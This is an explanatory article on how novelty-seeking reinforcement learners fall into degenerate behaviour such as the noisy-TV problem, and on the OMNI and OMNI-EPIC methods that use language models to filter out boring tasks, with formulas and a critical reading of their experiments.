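# Using language models to judge what is interesting, as a repair for novelty seeking that goes wrong

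## How novelty seeking goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually a person supplies the reward, such as points in a game or a bonus for reaching a goal. Curiosity-driven methods add a reward for novelty, or replace the person's reward with one, so that the learner keeps exploring without being told what to do. These methods work more often than one might expect, but they have a characteristic failure in which the learner settles into a degenerate attractor, a worthless activity that keeps scoring as new, such as watching random static or practising endless slight variants of a task it has already mastered.

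Since 2023, some researchers have tried to repair novelty seeking by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. How novelty seeking fails partly determines whether this approach does more than borrow human judgments of what is worth doing.

### Why learners get a reward of their own

Rewards are hard to write. A running game score gives a learner feedback many times a minute, but most tasks have no such score, and a beginner can't learn from a reward that arrives only at the end. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simulated maze of nine rooms. The learner starts in the room furthest from the goal, can step forward, turn 15 degrees either way or stand still, and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added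 an intrinsic reward, which is one the learner computes from its own experience (here, its surprise at what it sees), the learner typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* also argues that curiosity, even when it brings no immediate advantage, leads to skills that are useful later. For example, a pupil who does mathematics homework out of interest may end up better at mathematics than a classmate who does it for the grade. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents without any external reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of the agent collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although it never saw the score during training. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict,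 so the agent scores points by seeking surprise. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it also learns to stay alive.

Burda and colleagues suspect that this success is partly due to the games' designers, who lay out levels so that new things lead the player onward. A novelty reward may therefore look more effective in these games than it would in an environment that wasn't designed this way. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent still did worse than a random one.

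### Three intrinsic rewards

The simplest intrinsic reward is prediction error. The learner maintains a model that assigns a probability to whatever it might see next. Write $x_t$ for its observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for its action, and $\phi(x)$ for a compact summary of an observation. The reward is then

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An event to which the model gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1/256 carries 8. (In their experiments Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted summary and the actual one, which is the same idea for a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width.)

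Learning progress replaces the error with the fall in the error. If $e(t)$ is the learner's average prediction error on some activity at visit $t$, a simple version over a stretch of $w$ visits is

$$LP(t) = \frac{e(t) - e(t+w)}{w}.$$

*Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, which presents a computational model of learning in the brain, suggests the rationale that a system should explore where it can currently learn the most.

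*Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains the intuition using a computational model of learning in the brain. A system should explore where it can currently learn the most, whereas a reward for surprise alone tends to get it stuck in completely unpredictable situations. The reward can also be based on a rise in success rate instead of a fall in prediction error. According to *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, the typology of such rewards in Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007) groups rewards for better prediction with measures of how much a learner knows about its environment.

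Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers the third reward. His learner stores its whole history $h$ of actions and observations and keeps searching for a shorter description of it. Let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that a compressor $p$ needs for that history. When the learner improves its compressor from $p_{old}$ to $p_{new}$, it earns

$$r_{int} = C(p_{old}, h) - C(p_{new}, h),$$

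the bits needed before the improvement minus the bits needed after it. Newton's law of gravity is his example of a large payment: a very short piece of code that greatly shortens the record of every falling apple. Both compressors have to work on the same history. A history grows with every observation, so if one compared yesterday's file with today's longer one, growth would swamp whatever the learner had learned. In the basic version $C$ is the length of the entire program that reproduces the history, so the learner also pays for storing any rule it discovers.

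Rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error is an old idea. Schmidhuber recounts that his first curious systems, in 1990, earned rewards in proportion to prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a high error meant room to improve. By 1991 he had seen that such a system concentrates on whatever it can never predict, because of noise or its own limited computing power. His revised system added a second model that learned to forecast changes in the first. Noise produced wildly varying targets but changed the first model little in the long run, and the second model could learn this. Researchers continued to use prediction error, partly for convenience. Burda and colleagues chose it because it scales easily, and Schmidhuber still listed as future work how to measure progress accurately without repeatedly re-testing the compressor on the entire history.

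### A screen, a machine and a row of machines

Suppose a screen shows one of 256 images at each step, all equally likely and each independent of the last. The best possible model gives every image a probability of 1/256, so every frame carries 8 bits of surprise, however long the learner watches. A learner rewarded for prediction error therefore has no reason to stop watching, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. Learning progress on the same screen is zero once the learner has found out that the images are equally likely. Compression progress is also zero, because $n$ frames take $8n$ bits under the old compressor and under any new one. Schmidhuber makes the same point with white noise, which is boring because it is incompressible, and compares it with the input of an agent sitting in the dark, which is boring because it is already compressed.

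If a machine replaces the screen and shows the same 256 images according to a fixed code, the learner can work out the code with practice. The learner's surprise falls evenly from 8 bits to 0 over 100 visits. Learning progress is $8/100 = 0.08$ bits per visit during those visits and zero afterwards, which is how a good curiosity reward should behave.

Compression progress follows a different pattern. On visit $n$ the model saves a further 0.08 bits on each of the $n$ frames it has seen from this machine. The saving is therefore $0.08n$ bits, which rises from 0.08 bits on the first visit to 8 bits on the last and totals 404 bits. The length of the code must be subtracted from this total, because the compressor has to store the code too. A 50-bit code leaves a net saving of 354 bits. If the code is longer than 404 bits, the learner would do better to keep the raw record.

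The last case is a corridor with an endless row of these machines, each with a new arbitrary code unrelated to the others. The learner masters one, its progress drops to zero, and it moves to the next, earning 0.08 bits of learning progress per visit forever. If the codes are short enough, it also earns compression progress forever, and a known objection to that measure is that encrypted data can provide the same kind of endless supply. The learner does learn something at each machine, but after a thousand machines it knows a thousand codes that are useless outside the corridor. A learner rewarded for prediction error would prefer the random screen, which yields 8 bits per frame, compared with an average of about 4 along the row. Switching the reward to learning progress therefore stops the learner from watching the screen but not from staying in the corridor.

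### Learning without end, and for whom

The corridor is awkward because it resembles what many researchers want. Open-ended learning is learning meant to go on without end, with the system choosing or inventing new tasks as it improves, and the row of machines never runs out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition sharp enough to test it against. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches and tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error on artifact $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to $t$. The system is novel to that observer if

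$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that a longer acquaintance with past artifacts always helps with a later one. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

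The random screen fails the test of novelty, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the odds. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps being switched to arbitrary new channels. It may go on producing novelty, but it is not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The corridor is similar. Practice on one machine never helps with the next, so the corridor fails the test of learnability. On a strict reading it also fails the test of novelty, because a machine a mile away is no harder to predict than the one next door. A learning-progress reward does not detect this, because it adds up the improvement on each machine separately.

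This is a real gain, but the definition works only once someone has picked an observer. For example, a system that designs aircraft is novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, and not novel to an alien with vast knowledge of the subject. Interestingness, the quality of being both new and worth pursuing, has no separate place in the formulas. Hughes and colleagues locate it in the observer's choice of loss function $\ell$, which determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict and which it ignores. A research student reading papers attends to the method and ignores the font, but the formulas would also allow an observer that does the reverse. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because the aim is to produce things of value to people.

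Producing novelty without end is also difficult. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, ordered by how much it could learn from each. After about a month of training, it stops producing much new behaviour, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of its network.

### The noisy television in experiments

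The noisy television began as a thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulation. They had seen no sign of the problem in their games, so they went back to the nine-room maze, added a television and gave the learner an extra action that changed the channel at random. The learner still earned a reward for reaching the goal, as well as its curiosity reward. The television slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues published learning curves but no figure for the delay.

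Burda and colleagues tested two ways of summarising what the learner sees. One passes each picture through a fixed random network. The other keeps whatever helps to work out which action the learner has just taken, which should in principle filter out noise the learner cannot influence. In this test, however, the learner's own action changes the channel, so the summary probably still includes the screen. More generally, even a perfect model does not remove the reward, because the expected reward is then the entropy of the event, which is 8 bits for the random screen. Burda and colleagues add that the same problem can arise without true randomness, because a weak learning algorithm or a partial view of the world can make a predictable thing unpredictable to the learner.

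That experiment is old, but the weakness persists. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a maze of four rooms on an 11 by 11 grid, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. They added a coordinate to the learner's observations that took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and stayed at zero elsewhere.

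They compared two learners. The first earned a reward for reaching the goal plus a standard novelty bonus, random network distillation (RND). In RND, one network learns to imitate another, and the bonus is its error, which is high in states the learner has rarely visited. The second learner, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), had no novelty bonus and headed for states whose learned representation resembled the goal's.

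| After 300,000 steps | RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grid cells visited, plain maze (121 cells) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Share visited, noisy room added (371 cells) | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Share visited, irrelevant dimension added (1,331 cells) | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The noisy room adds 250 cells that differ from existing ones only in the random number. RND visited about 338 of the 371 cells, so at least 217 of the cells it visited were just noise. It also spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL did, and continued to do so after it had found the goal. Noise reduced success at the task only modestly. RND's success rate was 90% in the plain maze and fell by about 11% with noise, while SGCRL's was 98% and fell by about 8%. The difference between those drops is small for results averaged over as few as five runs.

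The 2025 result is therefore evidence of distraction more than of capture. The reward is also slightly different, since RND measures unfamiliarity and does not try to predict the next observation. But as in 2018, a stream of meaningless differences draws a novelty-seeking learner, even when the learner has a goal and the goal's location.

### Novelty search and the trivial variant

Evolutionary computation, which breeds candidate programs over many generations, has its own version of novelty seeking. The usual method scores each candidate with a fitness function that measures progress towards an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a function can prevent the search from reaching the objective, because the route there may lead through candidates that score badly. The standard example is a robot that must first move away from the exit of a maze to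 get round a wall.

Their alternative, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The method stores past behaviours in an archive. The student paper *NOVELEAT* gives the formula for the novelty of a behaviour $x$, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

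Candidates score higher in less crowded regions, so the population spreads out. In maze navigation and two-legged walking, this approach significantly outperformed searching for the objective. Lehman and Stanley concluded that some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective, a conclusion they called strange.

The results depend on how distance is measured, and a person has to choose the measure. If the experimenter describes a run through a maze by where the robot stops, the archive soon covers the first room, and a robot can then score well only by finding a way out. If the description also includes the number of times the robot has spun on the spot, a robot can score well just by spinning more, because that number has no upper limit. A robot that spins 2,000 times is further from its neighbours than one that has found the door, and one that spins 4,000 times is further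 still. The archive fills up with solutions that are far apart on the chosen measure but don't differ in any way that matters. Hughes and colleagues say the main difficulty in the history of the field has been structuring the search so that it regularly produces things that are both novel and interesting to humans.

The bottom row of the table comes from a test of nearly this kind. Bastankhah and colleagues let the learner move freely in a third dimension but put both the start and the goal at height zero, so no good route needs to leave the floor. The floor has 121 of the 1,331 cells. RND visited about 865 cells, so at least 744 of those were useless. SGCRL visited about 532, of which at least 411 were useless. These cells are useless because of the goal the experimenters chose.

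### Noise, trivial variation and self-made puzzles

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it is optimised as a target. When a learner is pursuing another goal, surprise is a fair sign of ignorance. But a learner rewarded for surprise will seek out situations where surprise is no longer a sign of ignorance. Novelty search avoids one version of this problem, since an objective function can mislead the search that follows it, but it makes distance from the archive a target too. The resulting failures fall into three kinds, which need different remedies.

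A learner rewarded for its prediction error will keep watching a screen of random noise, because there is nothing to learn and so its error never falls. Rewarding learning progress or compression progress instead avoids this problem in principle, though both can be hard to estimate in practice. Neither requires knowing what people care about.

The spinning robot is an example of trivial variation. Each new item is different, and the learner may gain a little from it, but the difference doesn't matter. Rewarding learning progress partly prevents this, because a variant that the learner's model already covers yields no improvement. It fails when every variant needs a little new practice. To do better, a system needs some way to tell which differences matter, which in the experiments above came from a goal or from a person's choice of distance measure.

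A learner that invents its own puzzles can build the corridor of machines for itself, making up one arbitrary code after another and mastering each. Burda and colleagues noticed a simpler form of this problem, in which an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making any actual progress. Hughes and colleagues guard against a related trick, in which an observer throws away a system's artifacts and substitutes its own, which are novel and learnable by construction. They require the observer to fix its loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. But the learning in a self-made puzzle is real, and an arbitrary code can produce the same curve as a law of nature, from 8 bits to 0 over 100 visits. A further requirement that each puzzle help with the next, as in learnability, would rule out unrelated codes, but not a long series of codes in which each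 builds on the one before and none is useful for anything else.

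## Using a language model to filter out boring tasks

A reward for learning progress keeps a learner away from random noise, but it does little to keep it away from endless small task variants that each take some practice. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, then training the learner almost entirely on those. The name stands for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, and the language model is the model of interestingness, or model judge. Two of the paper's four authors, Lehman and Stanley, had made the case for novelty search twelve years earlier.

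OMNI rewards the learner for completing whatever task the system sets it, not for making progress. The system uses learning progress to help choose the next task.

### The argument for a model judge

An open-ended environment contains far more learnable tasks than worthwhile ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways.

Researchers have written many formulas for what counts as interesting, based on novelty, diversity and surprise. Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising them keeps producing pathologies, in which the system satisfies the formula but misses its purpose. They cite about twenty papers and attribute the problem to Goodhart's law. These failures are a reason to try something other than a better formula, though they don't prove that no formula could work.

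People can often tell that something is interesting without being able to define interest. Zhang and colleagues compare this to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's remark, "I know it when I see it". The same intuition guides children, who pick up skills in play without meaning to, and scientists, who follow a hunch into a new area before they know what use it will be. Even if nobody can write this sense down as a rule, a machine might learn it from examples, which are plentiful because people write all the time about what excites and bores them. Foundation models are trained on that writing, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the models have already absorbed human notions of interest, and that a researcher can use those notions by prompting a model.

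The model's judgments can be imperfect because learning progress already steers training away from tasks the learner has mastered and tasks that are far too hard, so the model only has to sort the rest. Even a crude judge would help if it could recognise that laying the forks a centimetre further left is not a new skill. However, Zhang and colleagues expect a model judge to show its own pathologies once a system optimises against it, and they suggest correcting it with human feedback.

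### Picbreeder and human choice as a guide

There was evidence before language models that people can steer a search without defining what they want. Much of it comes from Picbreeder, a website that let visitors breed pictures from 2008 until about 2016. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) explains that a user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly mutating them. A small neural network generated each image by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour, so mutating the network changed the whole picture.

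The site set no objective. Users could publish an image, and others could evolve it further. According to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), many people with different strategies and motives often contributed to a single long lineage. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images evolved by over 1,000 users. Most of the images such networks can draw are shapeless blobs, but many of the evolved ones show recognisable things such as skulls, butterflies and cars.

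Stanley found one of the cars himself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that he was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. After a few more rounds of selection, he had a car. Nobody looking for a car would have started from that face, and the episode led him and Lehman to novelty search.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, tested the idea more formally by making Picbreeder images the explicit target of an automated search. Users had reached the Butterfly in 90 generations and the Skull in 74, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). The same evolutionary algorithm could not find them again when it scored candidates by their resemblance to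 the finished image. Woolley and Stanley argue that the algorithm can't be to blame, since it had produced these images before.

This is good evidence against searching by resemblance to a distant target. It is weaker evidence for human taste, because the automated runs differed from Picbreeder both in having a target and in having no person choosing. Kumar and colleagues later narrowed the result by training a network to reproduce the Skull with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. They got an effectively identical picture once they had rearranged the network into regular layers, but the two networks differed internally. Changing one weight in the network that users had bred could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one weight in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues take this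 to mean that the bred network would be easier to build on, although they compare only the Skull and two other images in depth.

A more direct test of OMNI's premise is to put a model in the user's place. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, make the choices. Each session started either from scratch or from an image chosen out of a sample of 100 from a shared archive. The model went through 20 generations, then published one image to the archive. The researchers repeated each 2,000-session experiment six times.

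The archive made by people scored highest on most measures. For how widely the images were spread, measured with a pretrained vision model, people scored 0.681, Gemini 0.614, and a control that made every choice at random 0.612. For how well the archive covered a list of common objects, Gemini's 0.087 was much closer to the human 0.089 than to the random 0.080. Gemini could therefore steer towards recognisable things, but its archives were hardly more varied than random ones and contained dozens of insignificant variations on the same fox or fishbone. When Gemini could see only the current set of images and none of its earlier choices, its archives were much less varied than random ones.

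Earle and colleagues got more variety by giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities, written by another language model. The archive's range of meanings, measured from automatic captions, then scored 0.734, compared with 0.730 for people. But 10% to 20% of the images in these many-personality archives were uninterpretable patterns, which probably inflated the score. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and was more prone to keep refining particular images, although Zhang and colleagues expect all versions of OMNI to improve as foundation models do.

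Judging tasks in OMNI is less demanding than choosing images in Picbreeder, where every step forward depends on the choice. OMNI's judge mostly has to recognise when one task is much like another.

### How OMNI chooses a task

The researchers regularly test the learner on every task and record its success rate $p_{raw}$. They compare this with $p_{rdn}$, the success rate of a program that acts at random:

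$$p_{norm} = \frac{p_{raw} - p_{rdn}}{1 - p_{rdn}}.$$

If random actions complete a task 40% of the time and the learner completes it 70% of the time, its normalised success is 0.5. Without normalisation, the system would neglect easy tasks early in training because the learner would seem to have half-learned them. When Zhang and colleagues removed normalisation in shorter Crafter runs, the learner mastered fewer tasks.

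The system then keeps two running averages for each task. After every test it updates them as follows:

$$p_{recent} \leftarrow 0.1\,p_{norm} + 0.9\,p_{recent},$$
$$p_{gradual} \leftarrow 0.1\,p_{recent} + 0.9\,p_{gradual}.$$

The second average follows the first with a delay, so the gap between them shows whether performance is changing. Suppose the learner suddenly goes from never completing a task to always completing it. The gap grows to about 0.35 after nine or ten tests, then shrinks to below 0.03 by the fiftieth. The task attracts attention while the learner is improving and loses it afterwards.

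Before comparing the averages, the system passes both through a function that stretches differences between low success rates and squeezes differences between high ones:

$$f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1-2p)}.$$

This function turns 0 into 0, 0.1 into 0.5, 0.9 into 0.988 and 1 into 1. A rise in success from 0 to 10% therefore counts about 40 times as much as a rise from 90% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues want this emphasis because tasks with low success rates are more likely to be new to the learner, and because successes on them are too rare to teach it much without extra practice. Learning progress on the task is then

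$$LP = |f(p_{recent}) - f(p_{gradual})|.$$

Because the system uses the absolute value of progress, it also samples a task more often when success on it falls, so the learner returns to tasks it is forgetting. To turn progress into sampling weights, the system subtracts the average progress over all tasks, divides by the standard deviation and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1.

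Up to this point nobody has asked a language model anything. The model's part is to divide the tasks into interesting and boring ones, which it does by the following procedure:

1. Take the task with the highest success rate that has no label yet and add it to the interesting set.
2. Give the model the interesting set as a list of tasks the learner can do well, and ask which of the remaining tasks are boring.
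3. Put those tasks in the boring set, and repeat until every task has a label.

For example, the learner may be best at collecting wood. That task goes into the interesting set, and the model marks collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood as boring. The next task added might be placing a table. The interesting set works as an archive. The system compares every other task with it, much as novelty search compares a new behaviour with earlier ones, but uses a language model instead of a distance formula.

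This procedure limits what the model decides. The task with the highest success rate enters the interesting set automatically, however pointless it is, and after that the model judges mainly whether each task adds anything to the set. In the corridor of coded machines from the previous section, the first machine would count as interesting. The model would then have to work out from the task descriptions that the other machines offer more of the same. It might well do so, but detecting repetition is only part of judging whether something is worth doing.

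The prompt varied between experiments. For the game Crafter, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was a player who wanted to learn "as many different skills as possible", and gave it three worked examples. For BabyAI, a world of simple rooms and objects, they told GPT-4 to act as a mentor. They defined interesting tasks for it as novel, diverse, sufficiently different from what the learner could already do, and "at least worth learning", but left GPT-4 to judge what makes a task worth learning.

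### What the filter does to training time

Finally, the system multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The effect is easiest to see with the task numbers from the Crafter experiment. Suppose the learner is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Without the filter, the interesting tasks get

$$\frac{15}{15 + 90} = 14.3\%$$

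of the practice. With the filter they get

$$\frac{15}{15 + 90 \times 0.001} = \frac{15}{15.09} = 99.4\%.$$

Each interesting task gets about seven times as much practice as before, and each boring task comes up roughly once in 15,000 draws. The filter would matter less if boring tasks were rarer. With 15 of each kind, the interesting tasks would already get half the practice, and the filter could at most double it.

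A weight of 0.001 is so low that a wrong label can nearly remove a useful task from training. This may be temporary, because the system sorts the tasks again after each round of tests, when the learner's abilities may have changed.

### Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The player collects materials and makes tools, and simple tools allow it to make better ones. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival parts of the game, such as fighting monsters and finding food, and counted the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which involved repeating a task a set number of times, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 extremely challenging tasks, for which they set the learner's success rate to zero.

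In BabyAI the learner moves through four small rooms and follows instructions to go to an object, pick it up, open a door or put one thing next to another. A task can chain up to five of these instructions, which gives 1,364 tasks. Most were too hard for any of the learners.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing tasks: OMNI, learning progress alone, and uniform sampling, in which every task is equally likely. They ran each method ten times in each environment, for 100 million steps per run. They counted a task as learned if the learner succeeded at least 20% of the time.

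| Median of ten runs (95% interval) | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 (0.09–0.12) | 0.52 (0.50–0.56) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |

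OMNI's lead over learning progress was statistically significant in both environments at all four points tested during training. The numbers in BabyAI are small, since eight tasks are about 0.6% of the total.

Subtracting the second row from the first suggests that OMNI's learner in Crafter surprisingly mastered more of the boring tasks (about 68) than the learner that used progress alone (about 46), even though the latter practised them far more. This is probably because making an advanced tool requires collecting the same materials several times, so a learner that practises the harder tasks also practises the repeats. The repeats were therefore a poor use of training time, whether or not people find them boring. A sufficiently good measure of how practice on one task helps with another might have filtered them out without a language model.

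Some of the benefit may also have come from avoiding impossible tasks. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so a task with no progress keeps some weight. Applied literally, with equal progress on the 105 possible tasks and none on the 1,023 impossible ones, the published formulas give the impossible tasks about 81% of the draws before filtering. Zhang and colleagues report that learning progress did focus on the tasks whose success rates were changing, so their program may discount impossible tasks more sharply than the formulas do. If it doesn't, a judge that labels impossible tasks boring would save a lot of training time for a reason that has little to do with how interesting the tasks are.

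None of the distractors was random noise, so the experiments don't show how OMNI would handle it. A task decided by pure chance would have been a useful addition. Its measured success rate would vary from test to test, and OMNI would count some of that variation as progress because it uses the absolute difference between two averages.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the original game with its survival elements left in, and OMNI again did better. But they ran each method only three times. With so few runs, the exact form of their statistical test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, so their report of significance at the 0.05 level carries little weight. The consistent direction of the result is still mildly reassuring.

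### Who decided what was boring

To test the model's judgment, Zhang and colleagues built an "oracle", a version of OMNI that uses their own list of interesting tasks instead of the model. In Crafter the list contained the 15 original tasks. In BabyAI it contained the tasks with a single instruction, which they regarded as the building blocks to learn first. OMNI and the oracle performed almost identically, and only one comparison between them showed a significant difference. Any gap between the two must have been small next to the gap between OMNI and learning progress, though ten runs are too few to establish that they are equal.

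The researchers read this as evidence that foundation models capture key aspects of what people find interesting, but no independent group of people rated the tasks. The researchers wrote the distractors themselves, decided that these were boring, and then scored the model by how closely its effect on training matched that of their own list.

The prompts also helped GPT-3 by giving examples of boring tasks. In the first worked example in the Crafter prompt, the player can already collect wood, and the answers label collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and making a stone sword as interesting. The other two examples follow the same pattern with iron pickaxes and stone. The researchers had used this same rule to generate the 90 boring tasks, so GPT-3 had to extend a pattern to other objects and larger numbers. The examples in the BabyAI prompt likewise explained that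 recombinations of known tasks are not interesting.

In a further comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions lie close together. A standard clustering program grouped the descriptions, and the system treated a task as boring if it fell into the same group as one already in the interesting set. With numerical repeats as the distractors, this version tied with OMNI on every measure over ten runs of 30 million steps. The main Crafter experiment therefore required little judgment about what people find interesting, since grouping similar descriptions was enough. But the embedding model had also learned from text, so the tie doesn't show that a system could do without human-made data.

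The reported intervals also capture little of the uncertainty in GPT-3's answers. Zhang and colleagues stored these answers, which come with their published code, and reused them across runs. The ten runs therefore mainly show how much the learner's results vary.

### Compound tasks and synonyms

Two harder versions of the Crafter experiment test the judge more seriously. Both used ten runs of 30 million steps.

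In the first, the researchers combined every pair of interesting tasks into a compound task, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, which brought the number of boring tasks to 195. The agent learned 6 tasks with uniform sampling (interval 3–6), 67 with learning progress (65–69), 96 with OMNI (93–99) and 101 with the oracle (97–105). It learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks with either OMNI or the oracle and 9 with learning progress, but the oracle was significantly better than OMNI on some measures.

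The clustering method did significantly worse than OMNI here. A description such as "collect wood and stone" is longer than "collect wood", and its embedding is some distance away, while "collect coal" has nearly the same wording as "collect wood". A method based on sentence similarity can therefore overrate the compound task, which offers nothing new to a learner that can already collect both wood and stone, and underrate collecting coal. Avoiding these mistakes requires some grasp of what the learner can do. The gap between the two methods is the clearest evidence in the Crafter results that a language model adds something beyond a distance measure.

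The other version added tasks that had different names but identical conditions for success, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people probably would, since anyone who can collect wood can gather it. But the learner received each task only as a set of words and knew no English, so it had to learn separately what "gather" meant. OMNI learned 307 tasks (296–318), barely more than the 302 (287–306) learned using learning progress alone, while the oracle learned 389 (380–393). Of the tasks the researchers counted as interesting, OMNI still learned more, 66 compared with 53 for learning progress alone.

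Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding to the prompt that the learner had no prior knowledge of language and perceived synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3 then marked the synonyms as interesting, and OMNI learned 393 tasks (376–397), matching the oracle. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their answers when given a table showing that success rates differed between synonyms, with no explanation of the cause.

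This episode complicates the claim that OMNI works by following human interest. This version's oracle classed synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting because practising them helped this learner. By that standard the original GPT-3 judge was wrong, even though its answer was closer to ordinary human opinion. Human interest conflicted with value to the learner, and the researchers chose the latter. They could see the problem because they had an oracle for comparison and understood how their learner processed its instructions. They acknowledge that building an oracle will not always be feasible in a larger environment.

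### A kitchen without a fixed list

The remaining experiment had no predefined list of tasks. It took place in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen where a robot can move around and pick up, open, slice and switch on objects. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 what the learner could do well and what it had tried and failed to do, then asked for three tasks that were both learnable and interesting. GPT-4 also wrote each task as a sequence of conditions that a program could check. When the learner could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. This prompt contained no worked examples because the researchers had found that GPT-4 didn't need them.

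For the two comparison methods, uniform sampling and learning progress, a program instead generated random tasks with up to ten conditions to meet in order. Each method had ten runs of one million steps, and a task counted as learned if its success rate was above 60%. Uniform sampling learned 0 tasks (interval 0–2), learning progress learned 2 (0–3), and OMNI learned 13 (11–17).

The gap is large, but the two kinds of task differ in difficulty as well as interest. A random task might require the robot to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice some bread, which is far harder than finding the coffee machine. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the random tasks were too difficult. They had prompted GPT-4 to avoid tasks that were too hard or too easy, so the whole advantage could have come from choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Asking GPT-4 for learnable tasks without mentioning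 interest would have separated the two effects. The researchers also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled, so the three scores come from different sets of tasks.

GPT-3 and the first version of GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these numbers measure only what a model judge could do in 2023 with short lists of simply worded tasks. In the kitchen experiment, the model also wrote the tasks and the code that checks them. The follow-up system, OMNI-EPIC, had models write whole environments in code.

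## Letting the model invent tasks and choose where to explore

In most of the OMNI experiments, people wrote the list of tasks and the language model only sorted it, so the learner could never practise anything the researchers hadn't thought of. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed that limit by having language models propose each new task, write the simulated world where a robot practises it, and decide whether the result is worth training on. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code.

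The long-term aim is a system that could create any learning environment. A model that writes code might achieve this, since a program can in principle simulate anything computable, but this version works within a single physics simulator, PyBullet. The extra freedom also makes trivial variation a bigger risk, because a model that writes its own tasks can produce slight variants forever. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions.

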